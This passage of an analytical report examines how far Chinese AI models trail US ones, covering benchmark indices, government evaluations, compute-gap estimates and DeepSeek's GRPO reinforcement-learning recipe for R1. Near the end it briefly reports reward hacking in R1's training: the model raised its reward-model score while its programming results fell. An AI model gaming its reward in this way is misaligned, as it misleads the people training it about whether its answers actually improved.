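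The two measures of the lag differ widely for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was about as capable at its launch in July 2026 as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released in February. The backward-looking lag was therefore a little over five months. But Anthropic had been offering selected partners a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, since April. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent pace, one will match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch (the 90% range is about 9 to 14 months).

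The backward-looking lag depends only on when the frontier passed K3's level, so it would have been five months no matter how good Mythos Preview was. A sudden American advance doesn't affect this measure until Chinese models approach the new level. The forward-looking lag does include such an advance, but calculating it requires a forecast, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because a backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI scores it below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind on its launch day. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have been over six months by the end of May. Launch-day figures are therefore lower than averages over all days.

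### One scale from many benchmarks

A model that leads on one benchmark may trail on another, so an overall lag requires some way to combine scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Its slope describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is then:

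score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 73% and one at 160 88%. If the slope were 0.5, the model at 155 would score 92%.

To fit the index, a program starts with guesses for every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope. It uses these to predict every recorded score, then adjusts them until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Models don't all need to take the same tests, because the fit links them through the tests they share. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

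The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is simpler. It averages a chosen set of benchmarks with fixed weights, on a scale from 0 to 100. scaling01 objects that people pick the weights by hand, with no allowance for how hard each test is, and that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. (An agent task requires the model to take many steps with tools, for example to find and fix a bug.)

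The choice of index has a large effect. K3's launch-day lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index but between 4.4 and 5.3 months on scaling01's preliminary estimate of its ECI. The shorter lag may still be valid, since agent and coding tasks are much of what customers pay for, and scaling01 accepts the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. A weakness of the ECI is that it describes a model with a single number, so a model that is excellent at coding but mediocre at mathematics gets a score in between that describes neither ability.

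### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the best American model had scored no higher, counting scores less than one point apart as tied. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April.

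For 2026, Epoch AI has published a lag for open-weight models rather than for Chinese models. The two lags are usually close, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not. Epoch found that from January to late May, the best open-weight model was on average four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), behind the frontier.

Epoch's four-month estimate used a more generous test than the seven-month estimate for Chinese models, so the difference between them doesn't show that the Chinese lag fell. Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag was six months. Epoch's previous estimate for open-weight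 models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so its figures give no sign that the lag is shrinking.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find faster progress. They argue that one set of tests can't cover the whole period, because a benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the top. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

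- **Early scaling:** open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only with Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which took about twice as long as catching up in the next era.
- **Reasoning:** OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's updated R1 matched it 8.5 months later.
- **Agents:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three data points are weak evidence for such a rule, and the last one depends on the choice of starting model. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 was stronger than Opus 4.5, and Zhipu took six months to pass GPT-5.2 with GLM-5.2. Also, an American company achieved the first catch-up.

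Lags on the Artificial Analysis index are shorter. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the launch-day lag of each model that set a new open-weight record. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June.

The newest overall figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison reports scored 55 on the same index at its launch in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

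Some people express the gap as a percentage of the score. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, compared with 9% in May. These percentages don't translate into months, and they can look small when both models score near the top of the scale. In American government tests, V4-Pro scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4-Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, close to the figures from the Artificial Analysis index.

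### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, generally finds longer lags. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, but still behind the leading American models.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and level with GPT-5. CAISI also uses item response theory, but it treats each task as an exam question and leaves out the slope. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then one of the newest American models,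 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek is more optimistic. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the model, it estimates that it lags by roughly 3 to 6 months in reasoning. The model did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and slightly worse than GPT-5.4. CAISI's figure has the advantage that CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which ones to publish. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

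CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, which was released six months before it. This is CAISI's latest overall measurement of a Chinese model. CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 later that month, but only on cybersecurity. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

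Cybersecurity has the most independent measurements. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 performed closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, on AISI's 70 short tests. On longer tasks, in which a model must work through a simulated network, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

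Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar result from October, when GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a version of the ECI that uses only cybersecurity tests. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### The case of Kimi K3

In 2026, K3 caused the largest disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's launch. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* called K3 the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. K3 ranked first in Frontend Code Arena (a ranking of models by the web pages they write), second on the index of the testing company Vals AI, and third on the Artificial Analysis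 index.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None covered cybersecurity or very long documents, and scaling01 considers none of them a serious mathematics benchmark.

K3 was much weaker on some of the missing subjects. In preliminary results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

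UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a similar weakness in a joint evaluation of K3's ability to attack computer systems. In one test, K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models averaged between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

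K3 has also done well on a private benchmark, so practice for public ones is unlikely to fully explain its good results. Willison (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that K3 was behind only Fable 5 on its unpublished test of long office tasks. However, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 scored higher on their own set of agent benchmarks. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

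K3 was probably close to the frontier in coding and office work and at least five months behind in difficult mathematics and cybersecurity. An overall lag of five months is an average across these kinds of work and may not be accurate for any one of them.

### Why the measurements disagree

The table compares how far two Chinese models lagged behind American ones on the day each launched. Where a tester named only the closest American model, the lag is the time between that model's release and the Chinese model's.

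| Measure | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | 3 to 6 months (reasoning) | 0.6 to 2 months (coding) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| US government, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |
| UK government, short cyber tasks | 5 to 8.5 months | 4.3 months |
| UK government, long cyber tasks | no figure | 6.7 months |

The differences arise partly because labs optimize for public tests. They can build training tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, and copies of the questions can end up in the training data. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026 measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had reached first. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The results for Chinese open models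 alone were nearly the same.

CAISI's software tests show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs, V4-Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is also harder and leaves more room for differences, so training for the public test may explain only part of why the gap is wider on PortBench.

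Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through other hosting companies instead of the Chinese companies' own services, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself, and it still found lags of 6 and 8 months.

A reasoning model can often score higher by writing out more working, because most benchmarks count only correct answers. DeepSeek attributes V4-Pro's reasoning results partly to longer reasoning, and scaling01 finds that K3 needs more tokens than American models for comparable work. CAISI limits tokens in its agent tests, so a model that writes at length may run out before it finishes. This probably makes some Chinese models look worse than they do on tests without a limit. Longer answers don't necessarily cost the customer more. Artificial Analysis put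 K3's average cost per task at $0.94, slightly below the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

American labs also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and the public got the related Fable 5 only in June. The American lead is longer when measured from the date a model is finished than from its release date, unless Chinese labs wait just as long to release theirs. scaling01 thinks Chinese labs wait less, and that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the lag.

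American labs have also delayed releases in the past, however. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it, and they put the delay from the end of Mythos's training to Fable 5 at 114 days. Longer American delays therefore can't easily explain why catch-up times have fallen since 2023. Correcting for delays properly would require knowing when both American and Chinese models finished training, and companies rarely publish those dates.

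### The lag that the compute gap predicts

A rough calculation shows how surprising a five-month lag is. The assumptions are that American labs' compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year, so a given capability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

The training runs in Epoch AI's list are roughly consistent with both rates. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, so training compute grew 3.9-fold a year between the two. Two years after GPT-4's release, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, so algorithms improved at least threefold a year over that period. But each of these estimates comes from a single pair of models, the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and neither pair covers 2026.

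Together the two rates multiply effective compute by 12 each year. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms has as much effective compute as the American labs had when theirs was a tenth of today's. The predicted lag is the time that tenfold growth takes:

lag = ln(10) / ln(12) ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

The observed lag is shorter, at five months. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so in five months it grows by a factor of 12^(5/12), or about 2.8. Dividing the tenfold gap by 2.8 leaves a factor of about 3.5 that the lag doesn't account for. Chinese labs are therefore doing as well as the model would predict if they had about 3.5 times their actual compute.

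The size of this unexplained factor depends on which measurement of the lag one accepts.

| Lag | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.4 |
| 5 months | 3.5 |
| 8 months | 1.9 |
| 11 months | 1.0 |

Chinese labs would need to be only about twice as efficient as the model assumes if they trail by eight months, CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro, but more than five times as efficient if they trail by three months, Raschka's estimate for K3.1 Pro.

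These estimates also depend on the assumed growth rates and the size of the compute gap. If compute grew threefold a year and algorithms improved twofold, the predicted lag would be 15 months, and a five-month lag would leave a factor of 4.7 unexplained. Across the Institute for Progress's 80% range for the compute gap, the predicted lag rises from about 9 months for a sixfold gap to 14 months for an 18-fold gap, and the unexplained factor rises from 2.1 to 6.4.

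The calculation also assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model, but a lab with few customers may spend more of its chips on training. Comparing individual models avoids this problem. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, so the pre-training formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. CAISI considers GPT-5 equally capable, and Epoch's speculative estimate for that model is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6.8 times as much. GPT-5 came out 8.5 months earlier, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, they would have improved by a factor of 2.2 in that time. This leaves a factor of about 3, close to the 3.5 from the national figures, though the GPT-5 estimate could easily be wrong by enough to change this result.

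It is also doubtful that Chinese and American labs have equally good algorithms, since American labs no longer publish many of their methods. If Chinese algorithms were six months behind, Chinese labs would have to make up a further factor of 1.7, and the unexplained factor would rise from 3.5 to about 6. On the other hand, if American labs' best models are three months ahead of those the public can use, and Chinese labs release their models as soon as they finish them, the true lag is eight months and the unexplained factor falls to 1.9.

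The model also treats each lab's capability as the product of its own compute and algorithms. But a lab that trains on a rival's outputs gets some of the benefit of the rival's compute, and counting the lab's own chips misses this.

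## Why reasoning training can narrow a compute gap

Reinforcement learning (RL) may partly explain why the observed lag is five months when the predicted lag was 11. In 2024 and early 2025, RL improved models a great deal with very little compute, so a lab with a few hundred chips to spare could keep up with rivals that had much more. This explanation fits the history of DeepSeek's R1 well, but it fits 2026 less well because RL now takes much more compute.

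### Learning from checkable answers

RL for reasoning needs tasks whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. It gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, without grading the reasoning steps.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem:

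1. The model writes a group of attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

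The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

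The full formula also limits how far the model can move. For each attempt, the training program tries to maximize:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

Here A is the advantage, and r is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before earns no extra reward in the formula. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

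GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory and compute than the older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from an unfinished attempt how well it will turn out. That prediction is hard because a reasoning model may reverse its conclusion halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. DeepSeek compared the two on a small model. With its usual settings, PPO did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO therefore also saves tuning, but it doesn't clearly produce a better model.

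### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the pre-trained base of DeepSeek-V3, without worked solutions for the model to imitate. Each training step covered 32 problems, and the model made 16 attempts at each. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same rise.

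The model's answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek presents this as the model discovering on its own how to reflect on its work. But at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. The longer limit probably explains some of the late change.

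R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. It started with a few thousand readable examples, then ran RL on reasoning tasks. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on the whole set. A second round of RL covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. R1's score was hardly higher than R1-Zero's, but R1 was far better at following ordinary instructions. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1 was trained, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%, so having seen the questions doesn't fully explain R1's 2024 result.

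All this took 512 H800 chips less than two weeks:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an early outside estimate of about $1 million for the RL stage, higher than the $294,000 figure. That figure excludes salaries, preliminary experiments on a smaller model, and the pre-training of V3, which DeepSeek said cost about $6 million.

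Chip-hours also overstate how much arithmetic the RL involved. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts. Assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 53 billion tokens. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes 6, so with 37 billion active parameters the total is 8 × 37 billion × 53 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.5% of the compute for V3's pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pre-training, based on chip-hours. If these figures are right, each chip did about an eighth as much arithmetic per hour as in pre-training. The chips probably spent much of the remaining time reading parameters from memory or waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

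Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including V3's pre-training, and that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The two models have nearly equal AIME scores despite this estimated tenfold difference. Epoch calls the figure for o1 speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training, so nearly all of the estimated difference lies in pre-training. The comparison suggests that a base model trained with less compute was good enough for high-school mathematics, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's RL was more efficient than OpenAI's.

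R1 is only one case. The general argument has four premises: early gains from RL took little compute, rollouts can run on chips poorly suited to pre-training, the method spread quickly, and automatic checking replaced expensive human data.

### Early gains were cheap

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known statement of this premise in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that RL for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could, for a time, produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. He thought that R1 and o1 had used RL on a similar scale. He expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending on RL to hundreds of millions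 of dollars and then billions.

Amodei was arguing for export controls and had a commercial interest in playing down R1, but Epoch AI's research supports the premise. Its paper *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new method rather than a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

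It is tempting to conclude that compute gaps matter little whenever progress is fast. The opposite is closer to the truth, as the curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to their RL runs shows:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, M is the amount that brings half the maximum gain, and B sets the steepness. With B set to 1 for simplicity, the curve gives the following results for two labs, one of which spends ten times as much on RL as the other:

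| Smaller lab's RL compute | Smaller lab's share of the maximum gain | Larger lab's share |
|---|---|---|
| M / 100 | 1% | 9% |
| M / 10 | 9% | 50% |
| M | 50% | 91% |
| 10 × M | 91% | 99% |

A tenfold difference in RL compute makes a difference of 41 points of the possible gain in the middle of the curve, where progress is fastest, but only 8 points at either end. DeepSeek could keep up with OpenAI in early 2025 because RL budgets were small enough for it to spend about as much as OpenAI did. Once a lab can no longer match its rivals' RL budgets, a steep curve leaves it further behind.

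### RL's growing share of training

RL budgets have since grown much larger. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months after o1's full release. They report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, examined how long such jumps could continue. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that reasoning training then typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest complete training runs exceeded 10²⁶. Two or three more tenfold jumps would have brought reasoning training to the same scale. After that, RL could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* treats this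 as a warning about the speed of progress. It also matters for Chinese labs, because once RL takes as much compute as the largest pre-training runs, a lab that can't match its rivals in pre-training can no longer match them in RL.

With all of its estimated 90,000 H100 equivalents running at good pre-training efficiency, DeepSeek would need about a month for an RL stage of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the efficiency estimated above for R1-Zero, it would need about eight months. OpenAI has about fifty times as much compute and could finish in five days at the same efficiency. DeepSeek has surely become more efficient since R1-Zero, but not by enough to close a fiftyfold gap.

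Reinforcement learning (RL) is still producing gains, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 show. This helps both companies in the short run, because they can improve their models without a new round of pre-training. But it also means that a lab with more compute can gain more from RL than they can. Neither company has said how many FLOP it used, and DeepSeek published no RL budget for V4, so outsiders can't calculate the current ratio of RL compute between Chinese and American labs.

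### Rollouts make fewer demands on chips and networks

In pre-training, all the copies of a model must combine their corrections at every step. Rollouts, the attempts that a model generates during RL, don't depend on each other, so one group of chips can generate an attempt at a geometry problem while another group in a different building works on algebra. Khatri and colleagues use some chips only to generate attempts, while others train on those attempts and send back new parameters. The generating chips don't wait for updates. In their tests, it worked best to let the training chips get up to eight steps ahead.

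With R1-Zero's settings, the two groups of chips would need to exchange relatively little data. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and made 16 updates from them, so the chips generating attempts would have needed new parameters about every 18 minutes. Sending 671 billion parameters at one byte each in that time takes about 5 gigabits a second, which an ordinary connection between data centres can carry. The attempts are text and need far less bandwidth.

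Rollouts also depend more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and the bandwidth gap between the leading developers is only about 6 to 1. If that gap applied to all of training, the predicted lag would fall from 11 months to about 9. Because it applies only to rollouts, the smaller gap explains at most two of the six months by which Chinese labs beat the prediction.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that suits a lab with no chips to spare. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any rollout (an attempt by the model at a task) when a more urgent job needs the chips. The system saves each token as the model writes it, so the rollout can resume later from the same point. Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would waste computation and bias the training. Short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would see too many of them and learn to write shorter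 answers.

A lab can spread this work only so far, because each group of chips generating attempts must hold the whole model. Just storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would take 35 H100s, and they would need fast links between them. The chips that train the model on these attempts also need to be in a cluster with fast links.

Mixing types of chip could also reduce the quality of the trained model. GRPO uses the ratio of an attempt's probabilities under two versions of the model, and small differences in how the generating and training programs round numbers distort this ratio. MiniMax noticed the problem while training M1 and solved it by calculating the last layer at higher precision. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, the highest success rate their model could reach on a set of mathematics problems rose from 52% to 61%. In those cases both programs ran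 on the same kind of hardware. The rounding differences could be larger if a lab generates attempts on Huawei chips and trains the model on them using Nvidia chips.

R1 doesn't test this premise, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which are good at arithmetic, in a single group of 512.

### The method spread within months

DeepSeek had a trial version of R1 about two months after OpenAI's preview of o1, although OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained the model. According to Epoch AI, several other labs followed o1 within months, some of them with several times less training compute. DeepSeek then spread the method further by publishing it. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" and suggests that nearly all RL work on language models in the first part of 2025 drew on it in some way.

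Epoch AI objects that Chinese and American labs adopt each other's ideas. A method that makes everyone three times as efficient leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. Khatri and colleagues, for example, did most of their work at Meta, but two important parts of ScaleRL, their recommended combination of existing methods, come from the Chinese lab MiniMax. One is the fix for rounding differences, and the other is a formula for updating the model, which they found worked better than a common variant of GRPO.

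Their study also shows that a good recipe can help more than extra compute, but takes a lot of compute to find. Some choices change only how quickly a model approaches its ceiling, while others change the ceiling. Without the rounding fix, no amount of extra RL would have taken the model above 52%. But a method that looks better in a small test can turn out worse in a large one, so researchers have to run long experiments. The team removed one part of ScaleRL at a time to see what it contributed, and each run took 16,000 chip-hours. The whole study took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200, nearly three times as many as R1 took on much slower chips.

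A lab that can read the results of other labs' experiments avoids most of the expense of running them. Labs that come second keep this advantage only while others run new experiments and release the results. The spread of reasoning training therefore helps explain why Chinese labs caught up quickly in 2025, but it gives less reason to expect them to stay close.

### Automatic checking replaced some human data

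Before reasoning models, labs improved their models largely by having people write example answers or rank several answers by quality, and a company with more money could pay for more of this work. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero on problems with known answers. Its reasoning tasks for R1 included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 problems from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

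Where answers were hard to check, DeepSeek could sometimes automate the work of preparing the checks too. Programming contest sites don't publish their hidden tests, so the company had an older model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek kept the tests that correct solutions passed and that caught faulty ones.

Automatic checking mainly helps labs that are short of money, by removing one way richer companies can outspend them. But it increases the demand for chips, because the model has to generate millions of attempts to learn from.

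This kind of training also works only where answers can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't judge them reliably. For general helpfulness it used a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. This led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to score higher without giving better answers. Its reward kept rising while its results in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, argues that even this was possible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. People also rewrote and checked many of R1's early examples.

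For V4, DeepSeek replaced the separate reward model with the language model itself. The model grades answers against written criteria, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs little human annotation. The method extends RL to tasks without a single correct answer, though a model that grades its own work may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

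How much RL can help a lab with less compute depends on where the new abilities come from. Guo and colleagues think that a pre-trained model already has great potential for complex reasoning, and that RL unlocks it if the lab provides hard problems, a reliable checker and enough compute. But they also describe new reasoning strategies emerging during training, which suggests that RL may also create abilities. If RL only draws out what is already there, pre-training limits what it can achieve, but if RL creates abilities, a lab could make up for a weaker base model with more RL.

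The way GRPO works favours the first view, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. In the other 98.4% of groups, every advantage is zero and the compute is wasted. With a stronger base model that succeeds once in ten tries, the chance rises to 81%. V3's base model had also seen more reasoning in training than the name R1-Zero suggests. DeepSeek says the model's training data contained much worked mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

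However, a model can build on what it learns through RL. If it learns to check its work, it may solve problems that it never solved before, and RL can then reinforce those solutions. On the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. This doesn't prove that RL taught it new skills, because a base model that is right 55% of the time already has most of the necessary skills. A better test would use problems that the base model can't solve even in thousands of attempts.

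Longer answers account for much of the gain from reasoning training, but length alone isn't enough. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711. DeepSeek also had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens than R1 did but hardly helped, because no attempt could build on an earlier one. RL had taught R1 to use the extra tokens, for example by going back to correct an earlier step.

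Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model reached a higher performance ceiling with RL than a model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A lab that saves compute on pre-training may therefore need more for RL and still end up with a weaker model, which is one reason for labs to keep building larger base models.

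Labs with more compute keep an advantage under either view, because they can pre-train stronger base models if RL draws out existing abilities, or run more RL if it creates new ones. The view that RL draws out existing abilities explains why R1 was so cheap, since DeepSeek had already paid for most of what it needed when it trained V3.

### Long tasks make feedback expensive

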